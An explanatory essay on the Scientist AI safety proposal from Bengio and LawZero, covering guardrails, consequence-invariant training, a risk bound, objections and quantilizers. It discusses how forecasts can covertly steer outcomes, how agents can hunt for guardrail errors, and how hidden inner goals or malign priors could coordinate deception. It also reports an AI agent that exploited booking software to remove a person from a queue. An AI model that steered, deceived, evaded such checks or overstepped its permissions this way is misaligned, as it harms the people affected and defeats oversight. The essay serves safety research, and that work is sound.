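In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed asking the AI about a world in which its answer has no influence, for instance because somebody deletes it immediately. The counterfactual oracle answers this same question, and in the bank example the answer is 0.5. The 2026 version can also predict what would happen if a particular forecast were released.

To make this possible, the designers treat a released answer as an intervention rather than as evidence, the same distinction that applied to the emergency loans. A depositor who hears that a well-informed system has announced a 0.9 chance of failure should suspect that the bank's accounts look bad. But suppose an editor asks what would happen if the newspaper printed 0.9 whatever the system believed. The number would then be no evidence about the accounts, and would matter only because depositors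 would react to it. The predictor must therefore keep its beliefs about the past and revise only its beliefs about what follows.

If the editor asks about publishing 1.0, the predictor should answer 0.8. Each such question has one right answer, so the predictor doesn't choose between possible futures. The scaffold makes that choice. It is ordinary code around the predictor that selects its questions and controls which answers are released. The scaffold searches for a self-consistent forecast, which for the bank is 0.6, and prints it. It can also withhold the answer, and a guardrail makes it do so if publication looks too dangerous.

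When several forecasts would stay correct, the scaffold chooses among them by written criteria that people can audit. When none would, it can release the one with the smallest error. In the example where the government rescues a bank after a gloomy forecast, the scaffold would release a forecast of 0.5, though depositors might prefer no forecast. That forecast would be wrong by 0.3, but any higher one would be wrong by more than 0.4.

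The predictor has to learn how people react to its answers before it has released any. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which a forecast affects its own target and adding the results to the training data. Fornasiere and colleagues would ask the predictor during training how likely an event would be if the system gave a certain answer, even if it might give another. They describe getting accurate replies to such questions as an open problem. This matters because the scaffold can find the right forecast for the bank only if the predictor can predict how depositors will respond.

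Events after a release can't change the predictor within the same training run. If depositors panic, developers may add that event to the data for a later run, along with a record of the published forecast. The next predictor can then learn that the forecast contributed to the panic. Byrnes's learner, by contrast, drew a false conclusion about share prices because it didn't know that people were trading on its forecasts. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so it can't pursue a plan by remembering its progress.

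Users could still build an agent around the predictor by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and then doing what it answers. For a public version, Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore allow only factual questions and exclude questions about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. Taken literally, this rule would also exclude questions about how depositors or voters will behave, which many users would want to ask.

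### The rule against training on consequences

Bengio and colleagues first state consequence-invariant training as an informal rule. It forbids rewarding, penalising, ranking or selecting a predictor because of the real, predicted or desired consequences of its released answers. The rule applies to the training objective, the way training adjusts the predictor, and the choice between saved versions.

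The rule forbids training on users' thumbs-up ratings, scoring the bank forecaster on its published forecasts, and selecting programs the way the owner in the hundred towns did. It allows training on the bank failures of 2019. It also allows the predictor to learn how a forecast of 1.0 would affect the bank, because that training rewards it for predicting a consequence rather than causing one.

Developers could follow the rule by splitting the objective into two parts. The first part fits explanations to past records. The second applies those explanations to questions about the future, assuming the same causes will keep operating, and the software prevents this part from altering the explanations. Without that restriction, training could change the predictor's account of why banks failed in 2019 to suit its forecasts for 2027. The designers haven't yet worked out whether the split also satisfies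 their formal definition.

### Reshuffling the future

The formal definition builds on the 2025 idea that a system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A shuffle matches each possible history of the world with a history that has the same past (possibly itself), without changing the prior probability of any event.

Suppose a fair coin will decide tomorrow whether Alice or Bob wins a cash prize. One shuffle swaps heads and tails. It leaves the past unchanged, and the probabilities stay the same because the coin is fair. The shuffle must also swap whatever follows from the toss, so if Alice would spend the money on a boat and Bob on a horse, it swaps the boat and the horse too.

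Write σ for a shuffle and Q(y | x) for the probability that the predictor gives to y if x is true. The predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x)

for every shuffle and every question that the predictor can answer. It must therefore give Alice and Bob the same chance of winning. If the coin landed heads seven times in ten, swapping heads and tails would change the probabilities, so the definition wouldn't count the swap as a shuffle. The predictor could then give Alice a better chance than Bob.

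The posterior always meets this definition. It is a ratio of prior probabilities:

P(y | x, data) = P(x and y and data)/P(x and data).

A shuffle doesn't affect the data, because they belong to the past, and it doesn't change either probability on the right, so the ratio stays the same. But a predictor that answers 0.7 to every question also meets the definition, so invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy.

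An untrained predictor will almost certainly fail, since its random errors won't be symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues therefore apply the requirement to the training process. If ν(Q₂ | Q₁) is the probability that a training step turns predictor Q₁ into Q₂, then

ν(σQ₂ | σQ₁) = ν(Q₂ | Q₁).

Suppose one predictor overrates Alice's chances of winning and another overrates Bob's by the same amount. Training must be equally likely to correct either error. Training that favoured the first predictor because its forecasts helped Alice win would break this requirement.

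This argument covers a typical violation of the informal rule, but exactly how the rule relates to the formal definition is still an open question. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that invariant training would be hard to verify from a predictor's answers. Many important outcomes also have no simple counterpart. For example, a bank's failure and its survival usually differ in probability and effects, so no shuffle just swaps them.

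### A point that moves left or right

The 2026 work illustrates the definition with a point on a number line. The point starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn. Before each turn, the system publishes a probability q that the point will move right. If q is between 1/4 and 3/4, the point moves right with exactly that probability. Any higher forecast has the same effect as 3/4, and any lower one the same effect as 1/4. (The printed formula has an inequality the wrong way round, but the discussion that follows it requires this version.)

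Every forecast from 1/4 to 3/4 is self-consistent, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to publish. A system built to bring the point to 5 could publish 3/4 whenever the point is to the left of 5 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right. While it was to the left of 5, the point would move half a step to the right per turn on average, and it would reach 5 in about ten turns. The point would move right on three quarters of the turns when the forecast was 3/4, so nobody could detect the steering by checking the forecasts against the results.

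The shuffle that matters here is a mirror image. It reverses every chance event that moves the point, so that a step right becomes a step left and position 3 becomes position −3. It also turns each published forecast q into 1 − q. Invariance then requires

Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z),

where z is the point's position. A predictor that forecasts 3/4 at position 3 must forecast 1/4 at −3, and at 0 it must forecast 1/2. Four ways of forecasting compare as follows:

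| Where the forecasts steer the point | Forecast at −3 | Forecast at 0 | Forecast at 3 | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 5 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | No |
| To 0 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | Yes |
| To 5 or −5, whichever is nearer | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | Yes |
| Nowhere | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Yes |

An invariant predictor can steer the point to 0 because 0 is its own mirror image. The point then spends about 93% of its time within two steps of 0. If every forecast were 1/2, the point would be about eight steps away on average after a hundred turns. An invariant predictor can also bring the point to 5 about half the time, as long as it brings it to −5 equally often. So the definition prevents a predictor from favouring one of two mirror images, but still allows it to have a strong influence.

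The result also depends on the prior. The mirror image counts as a shuffle only because the example's prior makes all possible forecasts equally likely. If the prior gave probability 1 to the system publishing the forecasts that steer to 5, those forecasts would match the posterior and count as invariant. Byrnes's oracle had a similar weakness, since it would print a manipulative answer if it predicted that "the oracle in Mexico" would give one.

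In a second example, the point moves around a circle, and a random draw after training decides where it starts. No position is special, so an invariant predictor can't steer the point to any particular one. In general, the definition rules out more kinds of steering when a situation has more symmetries, but only if the predictor's questions can describe those symmetries. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but don't analyse it.

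Even with an invariant predictor, the scaffold has to select one of the self-consistent forecasts. If its code selected 3/4 everywhere to the left of 5 and 1/4 everywhere to the right, the whole system would steer the point to 5. An auditor could find this instruction in the code, which is an advantage over a predictor with a hidden goal.

### LawZero and the state of the project

Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, launched LawZero as a nonprofit in Montreal in June 2025. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reports that it began with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million. Its donors included Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) reports that Bengio said the money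 would last about 18 months.

LawZero (2025) announced further funding in August 2025, a Gates Foundation grant for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms. It didn't disclose the amount, but *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) puts the total raised by then at more than $35 million. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* reports that the Canadian government later signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer", but doesn't give an amount.

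The July 2026 safety case is theoretical. It lists requirements for the software that would separate claims from facts but doesn't supply a finished algorithm. It leaves tests of that software, the predictor's caution and the predictor's understanding of factual questions to future work. Fornasiere and colleagues write that LawZero is building the system in stages and evaluating each component at increasing scale, but they give no results.

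Bengio and colleagues suggest an experiment that wouldn't require building the whole system. Researchers could retrain an existing language model on the rewritten data with the new objective and see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. A good result would support the method of separating claims from facts. It would be weaker evidence about a predictor trained from scratch, because the language model would already have learned to imitate people.

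## Scientist AI: the safety argument and the objections to it

Training moves Scientist AI's predictor towards a posterior that has no goals, but no real training run will reach it. A partly trained predictor gives many slightly wrong answers, and some combinations of wrong answers could do serious harm. In their 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to produce such a combination.

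The designers first describe a harmful event in ordinary language, such as the system copying itself to an outside server or persuading its operators to switch off monitoring. Before the scaffold releases an answer, the guardrail gets two estimates from the predictor: the chance of the harmful event if the answer goes out, and the chance if it doesn't. The guardrail compares them in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and withholds the answer if the rise is too large. The predictor is therefore checking its own answers, and if it underestimates the harm, the answer gets through.

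A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with the guardrail, its answers over the whole period of use raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a limit the designers choose. The baseline is a system that never answers.

### Errors that have to fit together

The argument has three steps:

1. Serious harm requires many false answers that fit together.
2. Predictors that give such answers are rare at every level of training loss, which measures how far a predictor is from the posterior.
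3. Training doesn't seek them out.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the rarity with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose the harm is that the chatbot gradually makes 100 healthy users seriously ill, and that each user's conversations contain 100 critical moments. The guardrail would have to pass 10,000 harmful replies. If one predictor in 100 makes any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all of them is

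(1/100)^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

They chose the figure of one in 100 only for illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent.

The claim that few predictors are dangerous has to hold among accurate predictors too, so the comparison must be between predictors with similar loss. Showing that few untrained predictors are dangerous would prove little, because most of them give useless answers and couldn't sustain a plan.

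The claim about training depends on the rule against rewarding a predictor for what its answers cause. To find a rare dangerous predictor, training would need a signal that gets stronger as it gets closer to one, and consequence-invariant training gives no such signal. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident if they shared some other feature that it favours.

### The bound

Sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random. Let C be the most that training can multiply that share within a band. Bengio and colleagues prove that, at every step of training,

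probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The proof is a weighted average. Suppose that dangerous predictors start as one in a billion of a high-loss band and one in two billion of a low-loss band, and that training raises either share by at most a factor of 1,000. If a tenth of training runs are now in the high-loss band and the rest are in the low-loss band, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most

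0.1 × 1,000/10⁹ + 0.9 × 1,000/(2 × 10⁹) = 5.5 × 10⁻⁷.

This is below C × R, which is 10⁻⁶, because C × R treats every band as if it were the worst one.

| R | C | Bound on the probability of a dangerous predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 100 million | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 1, which rules nothing out |

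These numbers are invented. Nobody has measured R or C, and Bengio and colleagues write that neither can be computed directly in practice. Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that even a 1% chance of something going very badly wrong is unacceptable to him. With R at one in a billion, the bound is below 1% only if C is below ten million.

The theorem requires C to be finite, but a finite C can still be enormous. The theorem is therefore reassuring only if R and C are small, and the separate arguments that they are small are informal or rest on further assumptions.

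### Is the dangerous share really small?

One argument for a small R is geometric. Suppose the predictors in a band are points on a sphere in d dimensions, where each direction is a different way of being wrong and only m directions matter for the harm. A randomly chosen predictor then has, on average, a fraction m/d of its squared error in the harmful directions. With d = 10,000 and m = 100, the average is 1%, and the chance of reaching 5% is less than one in 10⁸⁹.

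Real networks aren't spheres, however, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage can collapse if the harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss, because many predictors with the same loss would then make those errors. They require training to give safety questions a minimum weight, so that errors on those questions count towards the loss.

The calculation for the chatbot has a similar weakness. Neural networks learn general patterns, so their errors often share a cause. A predictor that had learned one false rule, that conversation can't harm a healthy adult, would let all 10,000 replies through. If one predictor in 100 had learned that rule, the dangerous share of predictors would be at least 1%, not 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues expect such a rule to conflict with other evidence and so raise the loss. That is plausible for a rule this crude, but less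 so for a subtle one about a subject with little data.

R in the low-loss bands is also hard to judge by intuition. A network with random parameters almost never predicts well, so R there describes the rare networks that predict well by luck. When Bengio and colleagues presented their 2025 proposal on an online forum, a commenter gave the example of drawing random parameters until the loss happens to be low, a method nobody would consider safer than ordinary training. R in the low-loss bands is the risk of exactly that method. That risk may well be small, but a typical random network's inability to carry out a plan is poor evidence that it is.

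Researchers could test the claim by searching for dangerous predictors in narrow loss bands, especially the bands where training runs end up. If they found many, R would not be small, but if they found none, they might have missed them. For C, they could check whether the quantities that guide training, such as gradients, predict which networks in a band are dangerous. If so, training might be able to concentrate on the dangerous ones.

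### What the theorem leaves out

Bengio and colleagues exclude several kinds of harm from the guarantee:

- honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power and don't form a pattern;
- misuse by people;
- effects that arise when several predictors interact;
- the behaviour of agents that somebody builds on top of the predictor;
- hazards that the posterior itself fails to recognise.

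Missed hazards are a particular problem for the theorem because it uses the posterior to measure danger. Suppose the data contain almost nothing about a new payment system, and the posterior gives a one-in-a-million chance that a certain forecast will make the system collapse. If the true chance is one in ten, a predictor that releases the forecast still counts as safe.

The argument also covers only harms that a single mistaken answer is unlikely to cause. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, describe a real case in which one action caused the harm. An Australian asked an AI agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking software didn't check who was cancelling a place, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. A single guardrail error would have been enough to allow this. The harm was small, but a single command can also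 cut off a hospital's power, and the argument can't multiply the probabilities of 10,000 errors when one error is enough.

Many small risks can also add up. Suppose each released answer raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, which the guardrail allows, and the increases add. A thousand answers then raise the log-odds by 10, which turns a chance of one in a million into about 2%. An honest predictor could raise the risk this much without making any mistake. Bengio and colleagues therefore also have to assume that the guardrail keeps the total risk within the limit when it uses the true posterior. They suggest giving the system a risk budget for its whole period of use, but leave the details to later work.

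That assumption also gives a simpler result that doesn't use R or C. If the predictor converges to the posterior, its risk approaches the posterior's risk, which is within the limit. This result doesn't protect against a dangerous predictor that appears partway through training.

Commenters on the 2025 proposal had already argued about how far a predictor differs from an agent. One thought the proposal drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems, since a program that only rates chess moves becomes a player as soon as somebody makes the moves it rates highest. Another replied that an agent's outputs depend on how people will respond to them, while an oracle's depend only on what is true, so only the agent has a reason to change its advice if a user always does the opposite. That is right about the predictor alone, but, as a third participant pointed out, people may ask an oracle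 what code to put in a robot and then install it, and the theorem doesn't cover the robot.

### Goals that arise inside the network

A network trained only to predict might develop an internal process that pursues its own goal, which researchers call an inner optimiser. In the discussion of *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one side argues that the model that predicts the data best is likely to be goal-seeking, because goal-seeking systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb. The other side objects that this treats the predictor as an agent trapped in a box and told to predict, whereas developers fit a model to past observations and extrapolate from it. The objection describes training fairly, but it doesn't settle what kind of model fits best.

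Hubinger and colleagues have substantially more hope for training on prediction than for most other kinds, because prediction is a simple objective that a network may be more likely to adopt as intended. A participant in the 2025 forum discussion made a related argument by comparing two extremes of training. A system that takes many actions per second and learns over several years from a company's share price is almost certain to be a powerful agent if it succeeds. An agent could also arise by accident in a system whose training score depends directly on its outputs and not on what those outputs cause, but this seems much less likely.

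Someone else in the discussion pointed out an opposing effect. If agency helps with hard tasks, a system trained without it may need more computing power to become equally capable, and the extra power may make agency more likely to emerge. Nobody in the discussion knew how to calculate the net effect.

Another worry was that a predictor has to understand deceptive agents in order to predict them, and might then apply this understanding to itself.

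Bengio and colleagues reply that it doesn't matter whether the false answers come from an inner optimiser or from ordinary error, because either way they must form the pattern that produces the harm, and such patterns are rare. This is the least convincing of their replies. A goal is a very compact way to coordinate errors, since one goal can generate all 10,000 false answers to the chatbot questions. The risk therefore depends on the share of accurate networks that contain a harmful goal, and multiplying the probabilities of individual errors doesn't give that share. Training could also increase it without rewarding harm, if the machinery for pursuing goals happened to improve predictions.

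### Knowledge that the system doesn't state

In 2021 Christiano and two colleagues described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a trained system to report the information it holds internally. They start with a system that predicts what a set of cameras will show. If somebody tampers with the cameras, the system can correctly predict pictures of an undisturbed room even if it internally represents that a burglar has been there. Similarly, a system trained on bank accounts might predict that next year's accounts will look healthy, although it internally represents the fraud that will make them look that way.

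Scientist AI is supposed to avoid this because users can ask whether the bank is solvent as well as what its accounts will show. The explainer's hidden statements also have to support the conclusion, because inconsistent probabilities from the predictor raise the loss. For example, if the predictor gives "the accounts are false" a probability of 0.9 and gives banks with false accounts an 80% chance of failing, then this bank's probability of failure must be at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and an answer of 0.1 would be inconsistent.

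This works only for knowledge that the system can express in words. Bengio and colleagues accept that a network may contain beliefs that never appear in its statements, and they don't claim to have fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) makes the narrower claim that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie, so people can trust it when it is highly confident.

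A guardrail can still work when its predictor understates a risk, provided the error is not too large. Suppose a network's internal calculations show almost conclusively that a software update will disable a hospital, but the network reports a probability of only 0.3. A guardrail that blocks anything above 0.01 would still stop the update. If the network reported 0.001, the guardrail would let the update through. Bengio and colleagues can rule out most such confident errors only by assuming that the predictor gets close to the posterior on the questions people ask.

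### Manipulators in the prior

The objections about hidden goals and hidden knowledge apply to a predictor that differs from the posterior. Christiano has also argued that a posterior based on a very general prior could itself be manipulative.

His argument concerns a prior that covers every possible program and favours short ones. A short program can describe the laws of a simple universe in which intelligent beings might evolve. These beings might realise that reasoners elsewhere use this kind of prior, and decide to influence them. They would produce predictions that matched a reasoner's data perfectly until an important question came up, and then give whatever answer suited them. A program that contains these beings could be shorter than an accurate description of the reasoner's own world. If it were ten bits shorter, it would start with 2¹⁰ (about 1,000) times as much weight, and the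 data couldn't reduce that advantage because both programs would fit the data equally well.

Scientist AI's prior covers causal models written in natural language, mathematics or code of any length, so it can probably express such a hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can contain a model of a malicious agent without being a malicious agent itself. If the malicious explanation came to dominate, people could discover it by asking the system to explain its data. The posterior would also predict the harm the agent would do, which would make the guardrail more cautious.

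The point about caution holds for a manipulator within the predicted world, such as a criminal who falsifies bank records. It fails for the beings in Christiano's argument, because they control everything their hypothesis predicts and would make it predict that the dangerous answer is harmless. The guardrail would then detect no increase in risk, and the predictor would count as safe under the theorem, which measures danger with the same posterior.

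Asking for explanations is more promising, since "beings in another universe produced these data" would stand out in a list of hidden statements. But this would help only if the explainer proposed that statement, and the beings would have every reason to make their program look like ordinary physics. However, nobody has shown that such programs would outweigh ordinary explanations, or that a network of realistic size could find one. The argument is a serious problem for an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power, but it is much less clear that it applies to anything LawZero could build.

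A commenter in 2025 raised a more ordinary version of the problem, in which several models of the world may fit the data, each with its own consistent set of answers, and a very intelligent system could choose among them without anybody noticing. This choice is incompatible with the training target, which averages over all the models that fit, so a predictor that reports only one model's answer has a higher loss. But the difference would show only if the system were close enough to the target.

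### Learning about causes without acting

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique of the 2025 proposal, argues that a system can't learn what causes what by reading passively, because separating cause from correlation requires causal assumptions or experiments. It concludes that a system that doesn't run experiments will always lag behind agents that explore.

A reader replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes come before effects and that people are usually right when they say one thing causes another. The critic answered that a system relying on such assumptions would only index existing knowledge and wouldn't be a scientist.

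The critic overstates the case. A predictor can learn the effect of loans from a trial in which regulators assigned them by lottery, without lending any money itself. The scientific literature contains many such trials. The 2026 version also includes explicit causal models, so the complaint that it uses only associations no longer applies. If the records can't settle a question, the system will be less useful until somebody runs the experiment, but averaging over the remaining explanations should keep it from being confidently wrong.

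### Getting close enough to the posterior

Since the predictor can only approximate the posterior, Bengio and colleagues promise accuracy only in the limit of enough data and computing power. Short of that limit, they would average over several explanations, leave a safety margin and withhold answers when uncertainty is large. They leave to future work an estimate of the remaining error for a given amount of computing power.

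A guardrail with a low average error rate can still fail against a clever agent. If it wrongly passes one dangerous action in 10,000 and the agent searches through 50,000 dangerous variants of a plan, about five will get through, and the agent needs only one. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio accepts that neural networks will always make mistakes and that a much smarter agent could find them, much as people find prompts that defeat a chatbot's safety training. He proposes having the predictor estimate how far it can trust each of its probabilities, so that the system can reject a question when the answer is unreliable.

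This should stop many attacks. But the reliability estimate also comes from a neural network, so an agent could search for actions about which the predictor is confident but wrong. The accuracy results apply to questions that typically come up in use, not to questions an agent has selected because the guardrail gets them wrong. Lu and Bengio treat the predictor as one layer among several, together with limits on what the agent can access, independent checks, and monitoring that the agent can't detect or alter. They describe Scientist AI as a set of design requirements and report no experiments with it.

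### Who sorts the claims from the facts?

The design depends on software that rewrites the training data as claims and facts, and Bengio and colleagues specify only what this software must achieve. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* doubts that anyone can build it, because researchers have spent decades trying to build formal languages that map onto reality. This is less of a problem for the 2026 version, which keeps its statements in natural language. The software still has to record who said each sentence and recognise the few statements that count as facts, but it doesn't have to work out what every sentence means.

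Even so, the scale makes this difficult. If the data contained a billion factual records and the software got one in a million wrong, the predictor would treat a thousand false statements as certain. The obvious tool for rewriting so much text is an existing language model, but using one would introduce the unreliability that the design is meant to avoid. The damage is limited by the rule that the software treats most statements as claims, because mislabelling a fact as a claim only deprives the predictor of some information.

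The critique also warns that human text will bring back the malicious characters that language models learn to play, even if the text is relabelled. Bengio and colleagues argue that an accurate predictor could in principle reproduce everything a language model does, because users could ask it how likely each possible next word of a document is. It could therefore predict what a malicious character would write, but would present this only as a prediction about that character.

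The labels should also help against some deliberate attacks. If a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the predictor receives a record that somebody wrote them, rather than an instruction to follow. If somebody plants a false statement in the data, the predictor likewise receives it as a claim with a source. However, an attacker who could alter the sorting software could make the predictor treat any claim as a fact, and Bengio and colleagues don't rule this out.

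## Allowing a limited choice over the consequences of answers

Scientist AI's predictor ignores the consequences of its answers, but the system around it takes them into account. The guardrail withholds an answer because of the effects publishing it would have, and the scaffold may choose one self-consistent forecast over another because it is less likely to lead to harm. Researchers call this kind of choice mild optimisation, which means choosing outputs partly for their effects, with a limit on how hard or how far ahead the system may optimise.

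### The case for some choice

An answer is useless if its reader doesn't understand it. A statistician and a worried depositor need different explanations of the same 0.6 probability that a bank will fail, and a system can find the right one for each only by predicting how they will interpret it. If it writes "six in ten such banks fail" because the depositor will follow that more easily than a formula, it has chosen its words for their effect on the depositor.

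Some correct answers are too dangerous to give. A system that ignores consequences would tell anyone who asked how to make a virus spread faster.

When several forecasts would each come true if published, as in the bank run where readers' reactions follow a curve, the system has to pick one even if its designers refuse to write a rule for choosing. If it publishes the first self-consistent forecast it finds, the depositors' savings depend on the order in which the program searches. A written preference for the forecast that keeps the bank open seems clearly better.

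### The case against

Any score for consequences gives a system a reason to influence outcomes through its answers. If developers score explanations by how calm depositors are afterwards, the highest-scoring explanation of a 0.6 chance that their bank will fail is one that plays down the risk. Limiting how strongly the system optimises for the score makes the distortion smaller, but the system still has a reason to play down the risk.

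Small choices also add up. Twenty consecutive choices between two acceptable answers can select one course of events out of about a million (2²⁰). Somebody who checked the answers one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them. The forecasts that steered the point on a number line to 5, for example, were all accurate.

The guardrail also needs a definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. They argue that the guardrail can manage with an imperfect one, because the definition affects only the guardrail and nothing trains the predictor to get around it. This argument is convincing as long as the guardrail judges one answer at a time, but less so if the scaffold generates a thousand candidates and releases the one with the least predicted harm, since that search also finds answers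 whose harm the definition misses. For example, if the definition counts only bank failures, the scaffold may release advice that keeps a bank open by hiding its losses.

So a good deal depends on where designers put the choice, and on whether anybody can look at it there.

### The guardrail rule

The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it, compared with staying silent, would raise the log-odds of a harmful event by a set limit or more. For an answer that raises the risk from 1% to 3%, the rise is

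log(0.03/0.97) − log(0.01/0.99) ≈ −3.48 + 4.60 = 1.12.

With a limit of 1, the system would withhold this answer. With a limit of 1.5, it would release it.

Log-odds measure how many times the odds have grown, so the same limit treats rare and common dangers very differently:

| Risk if silent | Risk if released | Rise in log-odds | Decision with a limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 3 in a million | 1.10 | Withhold |
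| 1% | 3% | 1.12 | Withhold |
| 50% | 70% | 0.85 | Release |

The strictness about rare events makes sense for catastrophes, which designers want to catch while they are still improbable. But few people would want to release an answer that adds twenty percentage points to a risk, so designers could add a second limit on the absolute rise in probability.

The rule counts a fall in risk as zero. The guardrail allows an answer that makes the world safer, but gives it no extra credit and never searches for such answers. This is a much weaker form of choice than ranking answers by their effects.

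The scaffold's code makes the choice. An auditor can read the limit, the description of the harmful event and a record of what the system withheld, but can't tell from these whether the predictor's estimate of 3% should have been 30%.

### What silence gives away

People who know about the guardrail can learn something from its silence. Take 1,000 banks, of which 100 are shaky. The system withholds its forecast for 90 of the shaky banks, because publication might start a run, and for 45 of the 900 sound ones, for unrelated reasons. Depositors who hear nothing about their bank can work out that the chance it is shaky is

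90/(90 + 45) = 2/3,

compared with one in ten before. The silence could cause the very run it was meant to prevent.

If the system also withheld a random half of its forecasts for sound banks, a bank without a forecast would have only a one-in-six chance of being shaky, but 450 sound banks would go without a forecast. The system could instead refuse to discuss individual banks at all, so that its silence would reveal nothing about any of them.

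A good predictor would account for the depositors' reasoning, so its estimate for silence should already include the panic. This corrects the comparison but doesn't make silence safe. If the probability of a run is 0.25 with silence and 0.30 with publication, publishing raises the log-odds by only about 0.25, so the guardrail releases the forecast and cannot report that both options are bad.

Withholding an answer can also do harm when somebody needs it. Lu and Bengio describe a guardrail that checks whether an agent should install a software patch, which might repair a security hole but might also interrupt an essential service. Suppose the predictor estimates that the patch would raise the chance of an outage from 1% to 3% and lower the chance of a break-in from 20% to 2%. With these same estimates, the guardrail's decision can depend on how its designers defined harm. If they counted only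 outages, the log-odds of harm rise by 1.12, and a guardrail with a limit of 1 blocks the patch. If they counted both outages and break-ins, and the two are independent, the risk of harm falls from about 21% to 5% and the guardrail allows the patch.

Bengio and colleagues limit their rule to situations where withholding an answer is the cautious option, and say that other situations need a separate analysis. For an agent, they want a conservative default action. Lu and Bengio would also let the system ask for further checks or for a person's approval. In an emergency there may be no time for either, so designers would have to consider the harm silence could cause before writing the description of harm.

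### Choosing among self-consistent forecasts

The scaffold chooses among self-consistent forecasts using written criteria, which can include safety. Bengio and colleagues would let it choose the forecast with the lowest predicted probability of the harmful event. In the bank run example, where 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent, a scaffold set to avoid bank failures would output 0.1.

This is steering, but an unusually honest kind. A newspaper that printed 0 for every bank in order to calm depositors would lose its influence once they noticed. Depositors who learn that the scaffold prefers hopeful forecasts have no such reason to stop believing it, because nine in ten of the banks given a 0.1 chance of failure do survive. (The predictor has to allow for readers who know the rule, since that knowledge may change how they react.)

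The scaffold has more room to choose when the match can be less exact. Bengio and colleagues let it use an approximate solution, which is sensible because a search may not find an exact one. But in the original bank example, where the chance of failure is 0.3 + 0.5p, the error of a forecast p is the distance between 0.3 and 0.5p. A tolerance of five percentage points therefore admits every forecast from 0.5 to 0.7. A scaffold that then picked the forecast with the least harm would print 0.5, although the true chance would be 0.55. It would understate the risk for bank after bank while staying within the tolerance. To prevent this, designers could have the scaffold minimise the error first and use harm only to break ties.

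### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting how hard the system optimises, whereas the guardrail limits which effects count. Her quantilizer starts from a collection of ordinary outputs, such as explanations that human experts would write. It ranks them by a score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random.

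In the bank example, the predictor supplies the forecast of 0.6, and the quantilizer chooses only the explanation. An explanation's score might be how well depositors answer questions about the forecast afterwards.

Let D(a) be the chance that the ordinary process produces output a, and Q(a) the chance that the quantilizer does. Discarding everything below the best fraction q leaves outputs whose chances add up to q, so the quantilizer divides each by q to make them add up to 1. Therefore

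Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

for every output. Now let c(a) be a cost that the score leaves out, such as needless alarm, and assume that it is never negative. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all outputs gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of an ordinary output.

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 100 times that of an ordinary explanation. If an ordinary explanation does £2 of hidden harm on average, the quantilizer's does at most £200 on average. If one in a million ordinary explanations is disastrously manipulative, the quantilizer prints such an explanation at most once in 10,000 times. A system that always printed the highest-scoring explanation would have no such bound, because if a manipulative one scored highest, the system would print it every time.

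According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's work, no other strategy with the same limit on costs achieves a higher score. This is because a strategy under that limit can raise the chance of any output by at most a factor of 1/q, so it does best by raising the chance of the highest-scoring outputs by the full factor.

It would be simpler to tell a system to settle for anything above a passing score, but it might then build a second AI that maximises the score, because that is a very effective way to pass. A quantilizer would do this only if handing the job to a maximiser was already fairly common among the ordinary outputs. It was safer to assume that this was rare in 2015 than it is now, when office workers regularly hand tasks to AI agents.

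An easy way to approximate a quantilizer is to draw 100 explanations and print the best one. This also makes any given explanation at most 100 times as likely as usual, since it has to be among the 100 to be printed. With 32 draws, the system has about as much choice as the low-bandwidth oracle had with its list of 32 answers, although nobody has inspected this list.

### Where the bound gives little protection

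*Explained simply quantilizers* claims that a quantilizer has a minuscule chance of doing something extreme. That is true only if extreme outputs are very rare in the ordinary collection. If the collection came from a language model that printed an escape plan once in 1,000 answers, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could print one as often as once in 10 answers.

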